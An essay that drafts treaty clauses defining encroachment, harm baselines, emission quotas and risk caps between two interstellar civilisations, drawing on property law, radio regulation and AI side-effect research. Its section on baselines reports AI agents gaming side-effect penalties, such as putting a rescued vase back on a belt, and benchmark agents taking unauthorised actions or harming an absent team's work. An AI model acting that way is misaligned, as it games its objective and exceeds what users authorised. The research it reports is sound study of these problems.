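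If bargaining cost nothing, Coase's theorem predicts that resources would be used the same way whoever was liable. Suppose adding a third steer to a rancher's herd would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it still costs him $3 and the herd ends up the same size.

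Rothbard has a good reply. A railway's smoke does $100,000 of damage to an orchard, but the farmer loves the orchard and would not accept less than $1 million for it. The smoke stops if the farmer holds the right, but continues if the railway holds it, because the farmer cannot raise $1 million to buy the railway out. B is attached to its wild planets in the same way, so the wording of the clause may decide whether they survive. A definition of encroachment can be neutral in what it requires the enforcer to look at, but not in its effects.

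*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes who holds a right from how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may destroy the right by paying a price that an outside authority sets. The law can also forbid the sale of a right. Property rules need the least intervention because the authority never has to decide what the right is worth.

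A property rule suits the enforcer much better than a liability rule, which would require it to put a price on a burned forest. A property rule is easy to apply to objects, since A can keep its machines out of B's territory unless B agrees. Applying the same rule to light is impossible, because A would need the agreement of every party in its line of sight, and any one of them could refuse. A limit solves this by requiring B's consent only if the light reaching B from A exceeds it.

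A ban on objects is also easier to enforce than a ban on damage. The legal scholar Henry Smith has argued that boundary rules are easy to apply because the boundary covers a long list of uses without anyone having to define or monitor them. To enforce a ban on objects, the enforcer needs to know where an object is, whose it is and whether B agreed to it. To enforce a ban on damage, it must also measure the change and trace its cause. It makes sense to use the easier rule wherever people can accept it. A can accept a ban on sending objects into B's zone, since its ships can go around, but not a ban on sending light there.

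This is judging rules by their consequences, as Friedman could fairly say, but the drafters do it once, with the parties' agreement, and the enforcer never has to.

### A boundary in bits

A mathematical definition might avoid the need for a limit. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposes such a definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, because he hopes AI systems could learn to respect the boundaries of living things. He thinks boundaries are especially useful in bargaining because parties with different preferences can verify them.

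Critch divides the world into four parts. The interior of the living system is V, and the environment is E. The boundary between them has a side that carries influence outward, as when a person speaks or acts, and a side that carries influence inward, as the eyes do. Call these O and S (Critch uses A and P, which would be confusing next to party A). The measure of improper entry, which he calls infiltration, is then:

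Infil = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Oₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Oₜ, Sₜ )

"Mut" is conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much knowing the present environment (Eₜ) improves a prediction of the interior and the outward side one step later, when the present states of the interior and both sides of the boundary are already known. "Agg" combines the results for all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. If the environment affects the interior only through S, knowing E adds nothing and infiltration is zero.

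*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration, though it acknowledges that every real boundary leaks. A virus can be a violation, but light entering a person's eyes is not, because the eyes are part of the boundary and pass the signal on.

Those leaks raise the same problem as Friedman's photons. Suppose B's telescopes are its inward side, and a photon from A's lamp misses them and hits a bare rock. Suppose also that A tosses a coin to decide whether to light the lamp, and that the lit lamp has a 1% chance of shifting one atom in the rock. The infiltration is then about 0.005 bits. A limit of zero would forbid the lamp, and somebody would have to choose any higher limit.

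Bits are also a poor measure of damage. If A tosses a coin once to decide whether to melt B's planet, the choice accounts for one bit. If A tosses a coin every second to decide whether to flash a powerful but harmless light at B's rocks, each toss can account for up to one bit. Over a year, the light can score about 30 million times higher than melting the planet.

If B treated a thick shell around its whole zone as the inward side, every photon would pass through the boundary and infiltration would fall to zero. This would remove the leaks, but an invading fleet would also score zero because it too has to pass through the shell.

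Critch's definition relies on infiltration, but it also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. He uses this requirement to distinguish a violation from an invitation. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each acts on its own decision rule and neither violates the other. This is a useful formal model of consent, but it protects only things that make decisions, and most of B's holding is rock, gas and forest.

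### Wording the clause

The formula cannot replace a physical limit, so the clause must combine a strict rule for objects with a damage rule for everything else.

The first is "object". The clause should count any device as an object, however small, because a microscopic machine may be more dangerous than a boulder. It should exclude natural dust. If A takes its planets apart, a few stray grains may eventually drift into B's zone, and it would be absurd to treat each one as an invasion. The damage rule can cover any harm done by a very fast grain.

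"Damage" is harder to define, because courts ask whether a nuisance would disturb a person of ordinary sensibilities, and there may be no ordinary party here. If B could define damage by its own use of the holding, it could build an instrument so delicate that A's lamp would ruin it, or declare that it uses the sky by keeping it dark. The division should therefore list the physical changes and the types of equipment that count, with the same limits for everyone. A listed change counts even if some people would call it an improvement, since B can always consent to it.

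Rothbard's distinction between tangible and insensible entry is the closest published model for the result, but the physical definitions and the uniform limits are new:

> **Clause 3 (encroachment).** A party encroaches on another's holding if, without the holder's consent, it does either of the following, or fails to stop its own activities from doing so.
>
> (a) *Objects.* It puts an object into the holding, or takes or moves matter that belongs to the holding. The enforcer need not find any damage. An object is a device of any size, or any other solid or liquid body more than one millimetre across. Clause 2(e) governs objects that natural drift brings into a zone.
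>
> (b) *Diffuse effects.* It damages the holding through radiation, gas, fine dust, gravity or any other diffuse effect. Damage is a change in the holding's temperature, structure, composition or motion, or interference with a type of equipment that the division lists, beyond limits that the division sets for all parties alike.
>
> In applying this clause, the enforcer shall disregard whether anyone perceived the entry, how much the holder minds it and what the holding is worth.

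## Compared with what, and caused by whom

Clause 3(b) defines damage from diffuse effects as a change in B's holding. To apply it, the enforcer has to know what the change is measured from and how much of it A caused. Suppose B runs a radio observatory of a type that the division lists, and A runs radars to track its asteroids. The noise at the observatory, in arbitrary units, comes from three sources:

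| Source of noise | Signing day | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sources | 70 | 100 |
| A's radars | 20 | 40 |
| B's own machines | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 160 |

Whether A has encroached depends on the baseline, the state of affairs with which the enforcer compares today's 160 units. There are four obvious candidates:

| Baseline | Noise at baseline | Excess today | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
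| The state on signing day | 90 | 70 | Responsible for 70 units, though nature added 30 and B added 20 |
| The state had A done nothing | 120 | 40 | Responsible for all its own noise, including the 20 units it made before signing |
| The state had no party been present | 100 | 60 | Responsible for 60 units, though B made 20 of them |
| A guaranteed level of 200 | 200 | None | Not responsible for anything |

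The state of the sky on signing day is the easiest baseline to record, but the sky changes over billions of years whatever the parties do. The common law does not hold landowners responsible for purely natural harm, such as falling rocks or spreading weeds, and Rothbard endorses that rule. A baseline that assumes no party was present excludes natural changes, though a star's natural output needs separate treatment. Under that baseline, however, A would still be responsible for changes that B's machines cause.

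Comparing what happened with what would have happened if A had done nothing isolates A's share exactly. But used alone, this baseline makes even the faintest signal a violation, which is the same problem Friedman raised about photons. A guaranteed level leaves A some room, but it should cover only the noise that other parties add. Otherwise, a natural rise of 50 units could put A in breach even if A had done nothing.

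### Two formal definitions of harm

Computer scientists have produced two rival definitions of harm, and each relies on one of these baselines. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an agent did with a default action. Leaving out the background conditions, their formula is:

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here a is the action, y is its outcome, ā is the default action, and U is how well off the affected person ends up. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced, with each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. So h is the expected loss compared with the default, and cases where the default would have turned out worse count as zero.

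Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the first treatment harms nobody, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated. Similarly, the enforcer cannot determine what A did from the observatory's total of 160 units alone.

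Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, in place of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the outcome leaves the person below d.
- H2: the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for a cause, Beckers and colleagues imagine that A had acted differently while holding some other facts as they actually were. Suppose A melts one of B's moons an hour before a third party, C, would have melted it. B would have lost the moon anyway, so a simple comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that C never fired, so the moon survives without A's beam. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving out A's effect on C's behaviour, though Beckers and colleagues object that this approach gives no principled way to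 choose what to leave out. An enforcer needs some such rule, or A could always excuse itself by pointing to C.

The rule can count a rescue as an encroachment. If A scorches B's moon while shooting down C's missiles, A has damaged the moon, even though the missiles would have destroyed it. Beckers and colleagues call it harm, but not "strict harm", when a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a worse crash. An enforcer could record an encroachment and let B forgive it, without judging how bad the alternative would have been.

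The two definitions disagree about people who fail to help. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice keeps her golf clubs, which she has no duty to give away. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Under the definition with a guaranteed level d, the robbery is a harm only if Bob's well-being afterward is below d. But then Alice harms Bob too, since he is below d and would have been better off with a club. Richens and colleagues prefer to treat keeping the clubs as Alice's default action, in which case she harms nobody. The difference matters between stars because a guaranteed level without a default action would make A an encroacher whenever it could have shielded B from C and did not.

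Beckers and colleagues also object that if prescribing the standard drug is the default action, a doctor who prescribes it would count as doing no harm, even when the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, so one can choose "no treatment" instead. That reply is fair, but it means that A's default cannot be whatever A normally does.

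Neither definition specifies the default. Beckers and colleagues observe that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not a waiter in much of Europe. A and B may have no customs in common, so the division has to include a written default. It can include both kinds of default, using a guaranteed level to decide how much is too much and a default action to decide who is responsible. Under Clause 1, both have to be defined by physical measurements instead of well-being.

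### What "doing nothing" means

AI researchers faced the same choice when they tried to stop agents from breaking things on the way to a goal. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from an agent's reward when the agent moves the world away from a baseline state. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

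Most versions of the penalty made the agent interfere when the baseline was the starting state. A conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry human, and the agent took the sushi off the belt because the human eating it would have been an irreversible change. An enforcer that used the signing-day baseline would have the same reason to stop B's forests from evolving.

The second baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a test of this baseline, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, if A, with B's consent, deflected a comet that would have wrecked one of B's planets, A could wreck the planet a century later without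 any penalty, because it would already be a ruin if A had never acted.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, removes only the agent's latest action. Each effect then counts once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing its good deeds. To catch delayed damage, Krakovna and colleagues run both versions of the world forward with the agent idle. This avoided both problems in their tests, but they point out that if an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Many of A's machines would be like that car. If A stopped steering a swarm of mirrors, they might drift until they focused light on B. So "A did nothing" has to mean that the mirrors were never there, rather than that A abandoned them.

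*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considered the same three baselines and again chose stepwise inaction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to the baseline of a world in which nobody deploys the agent. They add a second reference point for how bad an outcome is, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is worse than the first reference point but far better than the second. An enforcer can't use this scale, because both points are measured by what one designer wants.

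Other recent work uses permission, rather than a comparison, as the test. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets by whether they did anything the user had not authorised. Across 11 leading models, 15.2% of runs included such an action. *RLVP* (2026) trains agents with penalties for breaking stated rules. In one test, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model used seldom finished the task with or without it.

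Clause 3(a) already relies on permission, which is as impractical for radio noise as it is for light. Tracing the cause helps with effects like these. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents whose favours to one team could damage an absent team's work. A general penalty cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours. When feedback instead identified the exact code that had caused a failure, the agents could keep helping and choose safer ways to do it.

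### Who was there first

A was already making 20 units of noise before B built its observatory, and under some legal theories A would have a right to continue. Rothbard imagines an airport that sends noise over empty land, where people later build houses and sue. He thinks the airport has earned an easement, a limited right over someone else's land, that lets it keep making the same amount of noise. If it gets any louder, the homeowners can sue over the extra decibels. If the airport arrives after the houses, it has no such right. On this view A may keep its original 20 units but not the 20 it added later. The right would also be limited to the kind of use that earned it. Rothbard cites an early English ruling that a right to move carts across land did not include driving cattle, and A's right might similarly cover its old radar frequencies but not new ones.

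In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), the dispute behind Coase's doctor and confectioner, an English court refused to grant such a right. The confectioner's mortars had long sent vibrations into the doctor's land without troubling him. Then the doctor built a consulting room there and sued. The confectioner argued that he had earned the right by long use. The court held that the doctor could not lose a right by putting up with something he'd had no legal power to stop, since there was no nuisance until the consulting room existed. Rothbard considers the ruling unjust, arguing that people who arrive later know the conditions they are accepting.

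The court's rule suits the division better than Rothbard's in one respect. Under Rothbard's, A could gain a permanent right by flooding B's holding with noise before B built anything there, and B might leave its planets wild for a million years. His argument also assumes that people come to own land by using it, whereas Clause 2 assigns B its holding whether B uses it or not. But the rule in *Sturges* has a drawback too, because the doctor restricted his neighbour simply by building a room. The division can avoid both problems by listing the emissions that may continue from signing day, and by letting neither party gain rights afterwards by changing how it uses its holding.

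### A wire that could close a mountain

A hypothetical radio telescope on the Moon shows how fragile a use can be. A few ridges near the Moon's poles, the Peaks of Eternal Light, cover about one square kilometre in total and are in sunlight almost all the time, which makes them valuable for solar power. *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) places the telescope on one of these ridges, where it could observe the Sun's radio emissions without interruption. It would be a bare wire about 100 metres long, held up by posts a few metres high. Any electrical equipment nearby would spoil its data, and a visitor might knock over the posts.

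The Outer Space Treaty requires installations to be open to visitors, but it also requires visitors to avoid interfering with normal operations. Nobody can visit the wire without interfering, so its owner could keep everyone else off the ridge without claiming to own the land. Other states may ask for consultations about harmful interference, but the treaty has no mechanism for settling the dispute.

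If the division protected every use equally, B could silence every radar in A's system with one oversensitive receiver. Elvis and colleagues suggest time-limited licences, perhaps with compensation for those shut out. They also suggest testing whether the effect on others is proportionate to the scientific aim and whether the owner has taken reasonable steps to reduce it. These ideas are sensible for scientists who can judge each other's work, but an enforcer can't apply the proportionality test without deciding how much B's science is worth.

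Rothbard says that anyone who wants a soundproof room should pay for it, and the same rule works here. The division can protect each listed type of equipment up to a stated sensitivity, and B can shield anything more delicate or pay A to be quiet. This would sometimes sacrifice good science, particularly with instruments nobody had thought of when the parties signed. The parties could add new types to the list, but only if those whose emissions would be restricted agreed. Otherwise B could widen its own protection, and A would never know what it was allowed to do.

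### Ten million small emitters

Most of the noise at B's observatory might come from many parties that each contribute very little. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, but the number of stars at a given distance grows with the square, so each additional light-year adds about the same amount of noise. At the stellar density used for the protective zones, about ten million stars lie within 1,000 light-years of B. If each had radars like A's, together they would deliver roughly 500 times as much noise as A alone, and any one of them could stop transmitting without B noticing.

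The usual test, whether the damage would have happened without a given party, fails when many parties each contribute a small part of it. Suppose 100 parties each add one unit and the observatory stops working above 60. It would work again only if at least 40 parties stopped, so no single party makes a difference. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use handles this case because it counts any 40 of the parties together as a cause, and each party as part of a cause. But it doesn't specify how much each party should cut.

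One solution is to share liability, which Rothbard divides according to whether the parties cooperated. If they did, each is liable for the whole damage, because otherwise wrongdoers could reduce their liability by recruiting accomplices. If they acted separately, each is liable for its own share. His strict standard of proof applies to those shares too, and he accepts that victims of air pollution would then achieve very little. B would do even worse with ten million parties. A could not tell whether it was about to cause damage without knowing what everyone else was emitting, and that information could take more than a thousand years to arrive.

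Individual quotas are much easier to apply. Each party may deliver a fixed amount of noise to any other holding, and the division sets the amounts so that total noise stays within the guaranteed level even if everyone uses their full quota. A then needs to know only its own emissions and its neighbours' positions, and A's enforcer can check both. The quota should cover everyone who lives in A's holding, much as Rothbard would make the owner of a road liable for its drivers' fumes.

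Quotas waste capacity, since A has to limit its emissions even while most of the other parties emit nothing. They also have to account for distance, because the same radar signal is 441 times as strong at 0.2 light-years as at 4.2. A would therefore have to turn its radars down as another star approached, though it would have thousands of years to do so. Quotas seem worth these drawbacks because A can follow them without waiting for news from a thousand light-years away.

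No published source combines a guaranteed level, quotas and a test that removes one act at a time, so the following clause is new even where its parts are not:

> **Clause 4 (baseline and attribution).** This clause governs how the enforcer measures damage and assigns responsibility under Clause 3.
>
> (a) *Guaranteed level.* For each diffuse effect, the division shall set the most that all other parties together may add to a holding. Natural effects and the holder's own do not count towards this amount.
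>
> (b) *Quotas.* The division shall set how much of each effect a party may deliver to another holding at a given distance. It shall also list the emissions that may continue from signing day, by kind and amount. The quotas and listed emissions together must stay within the guaranteed level. A party that exceeds its allowance encroaches, even if the total remains within that level. Parties that act in concert to exceed an allowance are each responsible for the whole excess.
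>
> (c) *Attribution.* A party is responsible for the difference between what happened to the holding and what would have happened without the act or machine, if everyone had otherwise behaved as they did. It is no defence that another party would have done the same damage, or that the party once helped the holder. Failing to protect a holding from nature or from another party is not encroachment.
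>
> (d) *Changes of use.* Long use creates no right to emit. Equipment has only the protection the division lists for its type, however sensitive it is.

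## Setting limits on amount, probability and error

Clause 4 defines how the enforcer calculates A's share of the noise at B's observatory, but it doesn't yet set the amount at which that share becomes an encroachment. It also doesn't cover accidents that may never happen, or wrong instrument readings. The parties have to agree on a number for each of these before the probes leave.

### How radio regulators set limits

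Radio regulators have long limited the amount of interference, because radio users share a medium that cannot be physically divided. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules. Its background note *Radio Interference* defines interference as harmful if it endangers a navigation or safety service, or "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" another service that follows the rules. *The Untold History of Harmful Interference in the Regulation of Radio Frequency Communications* (2025) traces the definition to two conferences in Atlantic City in 1947.

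An enforcer can't apply a word like "seriously" without further instructions, and people struggle with it too. The engineers' association IEEE has complained that ambiguity in the American version discourages investment, as Interference Technology reports in *IEEE Recommends Clarifying "Harmful Exposure"*.

Engineers mostly work with limits set well below the level that causes harm. *Interference Management Procedures* (2022), from Egypt's telecoms regulator, the NTRA, reproduces the ITU's terms. Interference is "permissible" if it meets numerical criteria. It is "accepted" if it exceeds them but the governments concerned have agreed to it, without prejudice to anyone else. The division can work the same way. A's quota sets how much noise is permissible, and B may accept more from A as long as no third party has to.

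One ITU threshold requires satellite operators to coordinate, but exceeding it breaks no rule. Every receiver has some background noise, which engineers express as a temperature. Before a new satellite network starts up, its planners use an ITU method to calculate how much it would raise the noise temperature of existing networks. If the rise exceeds the usual trigger of 6%, the two sides must coordinate. According to the technical glossary RF Essentials, a 6% rise weakens the signal relative to the noise by only about a quarter of a decibel, and the trigger is set low so that the two sides talk early. At B's observatory, where natural sources contribute 100 units of noise, a 6% trigger would be 6 units. Since A and B need 8.4 years to exchange messages, their enforcers could use the trigger to begin close measurement instead of negotiations.

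The ITU also sets actual limits, and the most instructive ones protect geostationary satellites. These circle the equator once a day, so a dish on the ground can point at one permanently. Constellations in low orbit, such as Starlink, use some of the same frequencies and keep crossing the dish's view. Since 2000, the ITU has capped their "equivalent power flux density" (EPFD). Leaving out the conversion to decibels, the formula is:

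EPFD = Σ Pᵢ · Gₜ/(4πdᵢ²) · Gᵣ/Gᵣ,max

The sum runs over all the satellites in view. Pᵢ is a satellite's power, Gₜ is how strongly its antenna concentrates that power towards the dish, and dᵢ is its distance. The last fraction is the dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction divided by its sensitivity straight ahead. A satellite off to one side, where the dish is a thousandth as sensitive, therefore adds a thousandth of what it would add if the dish pointed straight at it.

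This is close to what Clause 4 needs. The formula limits the energy that reaches a standard type of receiver, regardless of the owner's opinion. One cap applies to each constellation and another to all of them together, much like the quotas and the guaranteed level. Operators must also pass a check by ITU software before they begin service, so nobody has to wait for damage before acting.

### The dispute over the satellite limits

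On 30 April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, adopted an alternative to these limits for service within the United States. Its order, *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), explains that engineers based the limits on theoretical designs from the 1990s. Geostationary networks can now adjust their signals to cope with interference, so the FCC thinks the limits protect them too much. It expects benefits of more than $2 billion and cites estimates by two constellation operators, SpaceX and Amazon, that constellations could carry 100% to 700% more traffic with the same satellites.

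When operators cannot agree privately, the new rules mostly limit the effects of interference. A constellation may reduce the average data rate of an adaptive geostationary link by no more than 3%, and may increase the share of time the link is down by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A separate noise limit applies to older links that cannot adapt.

The geostationary operators Viasat, SES and Eutelsat objected. SES argued that nobody could tell in practice whether a particular constellation was exceeding a limit on lost data. The FCC replied that the old limits have the same problem. SES also said that companies had designed and launched satellites expecting the old limits to last.

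Outside the United States, the limits set in 2000 still apply, except where a country allows them to be exceeded on its own territory. The ITU's members agreed in 2023 to study the limits, but "without any regulatory consequences", and the studies have gone badly. At one meeting in May 2025, the participants could not agree on a title for their document. The FCC blames delaying tactics for the lack of progress.

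The next chance for a change is the World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027. *A US Agenda for World Radiocommunication Conference 27* (Kane and Scherer, 2026), a think-tank paper, urges the United States to seek revision there, arguing that "the optimal level of interference is not zero". Arielle Roth, head of the US telecoms agency NTIA, supports other countries updating their limits, according to *NTIA to Release 7 GHz Study at Dec. 10 Event in Washington* (Neenan, 2026). *U.S. Finalizes Spectrum Positions Early for WRC* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the US government had settled its position by 20 November and planned to promote the FCC's rules abroad.

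For an interstellar division, a limit on energy received is better than a limit on results, because A can calculate at home how much radio power its radars deliver to B's observatory but not how much data B is losing. That loss depends on equipment 4.2 light-years away, which B may have replaced since its last message. But the FCC is right that fixed limits go out of date. The old limits lasted 26 years before a major regulator replaced them, and the division may have to last for billions of years. The FCC also complains that constellations had to meet the old limits even if the operators they might disturb would have accepted more interference. The division can avoid this by letting B consent to more noise.

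The FCC's order measures lost service in absolute terms, which is worth copying because a relative measure can treat very different losses as equal. If a link that works 99.99% of the time drops to 99.98%, its downtime doubles, but it loses only 0.01% of the time. A link that works 99.5% of the time would lose 0.5%, or 50 times as much, if its downtime doubled. A relative measure would also let B tighten the restrictions on A by building a quieter receiver, which is tolerable when the measure serves as a tripwire but not when it sets a limit.

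The order also limits both the long-term average and short interruptions. If only the average were limited, A could save up a year's allowance of one unit of energy per second and deliver about 30 million units in a single second. The limits apply at every location the operator has to analyse, so the worst-affected place sets the standard. This matters because a beam that burned one valley on B's planet might hardly change the planet's average temperature.

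The division should set a limit for all of B's neighbours together, because B has ten million of them within 1,000 light-years. It should not copy the FCC's decision to set no such limit for all constellations together.

### "Harmful" and "serious" without a number

The Outer Space Treaty requires states to consult each other before an activity that could cause "potentially harmful interference", but it doesn't define the phrase or set a numerical limit. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) also describes the treaty as weakly enforced and reliant on goodwill. Goodwill may be adequate among governments that meet regularly, but an enforcer in A's system would need a defined limit to tell whether A's radars were breaking the rule.

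The Trail Smelter case began with similar language and ended with numerical limits. Sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was drifting down a valley and damaging crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal appointed by Canada and the United States held that no state may allow its territory to be a source of fumes that injure another, "when the case is of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. This principle is now a foundation of international environmental law, but it would be of little use to an enforcer.

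But the tribunal also wrote operating rules for the smelter. They capped its sulphur emissions hour by hour, according to the season, the wind and air turbulence. If a recorder near the border showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for 40 minutes in the growing season, the smelter had to cut back unless the wind was favourable. Scientists had studied the valley for years before the tribunal chose these figures. The parties to the division can do the same kind of work in advance. They can use the words "serious consequence" to guide their negotiations, then give the enforcer only the resulting numbers.

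### How small a chance is too small to count

Suppose A builds a swarm of mirrors that has a one-in-a-million chance per century of failing and burning B's forests. Building the mirrors might itself count as encroachment, or A might encroach only if they fail.

In a passage that Sobel quotes, Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a rights-violating harm could be for imposing that risk to still violate someone's rights. The cutoff could be the same for all harms or lower for worse ones. A natural way to set a lower cutoff for worse harms is to multiply the severity of a harm by its probability and forbid any act whose expected harm exceeds a fixed value.

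Nozick thought that believers in natural rights could not accept this solution. They hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so they set no minimum for harms that are certain. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying something worth a million pins carries the same expected loss as stealing one pin, which makes it hard to see why they should set a minimum for risks.

Sobel finds this persuasive. He points out that if every infringement is also equally serious, flying a plane over someone's house would be wrong even if the chance of crashing into them were one in a trillion. Throwing a stick for his dog would be wrong too, since it might hit someone he hadn't seen. Counting only the risks that end in harm doesn't solve the problem, because a person who played Russian roulette on an unwilling victim would then have done nothing wrong if the gun didn't fire.

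Clause 3(a) is open to the same argument because it sets no minimum for objects. Anything A launches has some chance of ending up in B's zone, so a strict reading would ground A's entire fleet. The drafters can avoid this problem because they don't have to derive a cutoff from natural rights. The parties can agree on a number, as they agree on a date for the list of stars, without showing that it is the only correct one. But Nozick's argument means the enforcer could never work out that number for itself from the idea of a holding.

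The enforcer can't use expected harm either, since it would have to decide how bad it is to lose a forest. The division could instead use a physical measure and cap the chance of an accident multiplied by its size, with size measured as a multiple of the heat limit. If an accident that delivers twice the limit may have a chance of one in 2,000 per century, one that delivers a million times the limit may have a chance of only one in a billion. A's mirrors, with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, would be too dangerous if they could deliver a million times the limit.

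This rule treats an accident with a thousand times the heat as a thousand times as bad, which isn't quite right. A little extra warmth may not harm a forest, but a few dozen degrees can kill it. The parties could correct for this by adding steps to the scale for particular types of holding. Their enforcers would still work with temperatures, but each added step would give the parties more room to argue.

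### Separating the risk from the harm

Even with a cap on risk, the division needs a rule for cases where A stays under the cap but causes harm through bad luck. *Property and Half-Torts* (Fennell, 2007) helps here by dividing a tort, which is a civil wrong such as polluting a neighbour's land, into risk and harm. In one example, a factory emits fumes (the risk) and a neighbour ends up with dirty laundry or damaged lungs (the harm). Luck, such as a change in the wind, can prevent the harm, and so can the neighbour's own precautions.

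Fennell argues that a factory has at most a privilege to engage in the activity that produces its fumes. Society has to decide separately whether to permit the risk and who should pay for any harm. Lawyers who ask whether the factory has a "right to pollute" tend to confuse these questions. Tort law connects a particular harm with a particular risky act, whereas regulation can control either one alone.

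She describes property as a "leaky bucket of gambles". Owners make bets within their boundaries and usually keep the gains and bear the losses themselves. When an activity is too large for its boundaries, someone else may bear the losses. If A tests a reactor that could destroy only A's planet, the enforcer has no reason to interfere, however reckless the test. If the explosion could reach B, then B bears part of the risk of A's bet.

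The division can therefore treat risk and harm as separate grounds for enforcement. The enforcer may stop A for exceeding the cap even if nothing has gone wrong. It must let A proceed under the cap, but if the accident happens, A has still encroached and must repair the damage. A bears this burden because it chose to take the risk and B didn't, though the rule may seem harsh if A was careful. The rule also gives A a reason to reduce the risk even when it is already below the cap.

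Harm can be repaired only if somebody survives to repair it. Some risks could leave no survivors, so the enforcer has to act on those before any harm occurs.

### Experiments that might destroy the vacuum

Vacuum decay is the extreme case. Our vacuum, the current state of the fields that fill space, may not be their lowest-energy state, just as a ball can rest in a hollow partway down a hill. If something pushed a small region into a lower state, that region would grow into a bubble expanding at almost the speed of light, and matter as we know it could not exist inside. B would have essentially no warning, because the light from A's accident would arrive only just ahead of the bubble.

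Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that spreading out makes such a disaster nearly inevitable. A larger civilisation is safer from most dangers, since a local disaster can't kill everyone. It is less safe from vacuum decay, because any one of its independent members could end it. If each of N systems has an independent chance p of triggering decay in a century, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

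P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a trillion and there are 100 billion systems, P is about 10% per century. Over a thousand years it rises to 63%, and over ten thousand to nearly 100%. To keep the total risk below one in a million for ten billion years, each system's chance would have to be no more than about 10⁻²⁵ per century.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could do this. Nobody knows whether the vacuum can decay at all. Stone's personal guess is a 50% chance that it can, though calculations make spontaneous decay extremely unlikely even over cosmic timescales. The best evidence on whether experiments could trigger decay comes from cosmic rays, natural particles that travel at nearly the speed of light. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays had already collided at energies far above those of any accelerator without destroying anything. The most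 energetic cosmic ray on record, striking a proton at rest, would produce a collision about 50 times as energetic as those in the Large Hadron Collider. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because anyone inside a bubble would not have survived to report it. It also covers only conditions that nature has produced, and a civilisation with the power of a star might go well beyond them.

The multiplication can also be wrong. It is correct if each experiment has its own small, random chance of starting a bubble, or if each system might have an accident. But much of the uncertainty is about the laws of physics, which are presumably the same everywhere. If an experiment is harmless in A's system because the vacuum is stable, it is harmless in the other 100 billion as well. If it always triggers decay, the first system to try it will destroy itself and, in time, every other system the bubble can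 reach. In either case, repeating the experiment elsewhere adds no risk.

A commenter on Stone's essay raised a different objection, that a civilisation able to settle the stars would already have a superintelligence controlling what anyone could build. Stone replied that the first interstellar mission might leave before such a superintelligence existed. Even if the superintelligence came first, it would still need to know which experiments to forbid.

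An enforcer could not use a probability cap of 10⁻²⁵ to decide what to allow, because no calculation is that trustworthy. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that its theory contains an important mistake would be far larger than the cap. The enforcer would have to forbid everything or claim a precision it didn't have.

The rate of natural collisions is a better standard. If all parties together produce collisions of a given energy and density no more often than natural events do, they can at most double a risk that everyone already bears. Each party can have a share of that total, and its enforcer can check energies and densities without estimating the chance of decay. Anything beyond what occurs naturally would need the consent of every party that a bubble could reach, which in practice would ban it. Some physics might then remain unknown forever, and a party that values knowledge above everything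 else would lose a great deal. The ban seems justified despite this loss because B, unlike the victim of an ordinary accident, could neither escape nor be compensated.

### A hundred false accusations a year

Even with a perfect limit, measurement error can lead the enforcer to make false accusations. Suppose A's allowance at B's observatory is 40 units, A delivers exactly 40, and the enforcer's measurements have a typical error (standard deviation) of one unit. If the enforcer acts on any reading above 40, it will wrongly accuse A about half the time.

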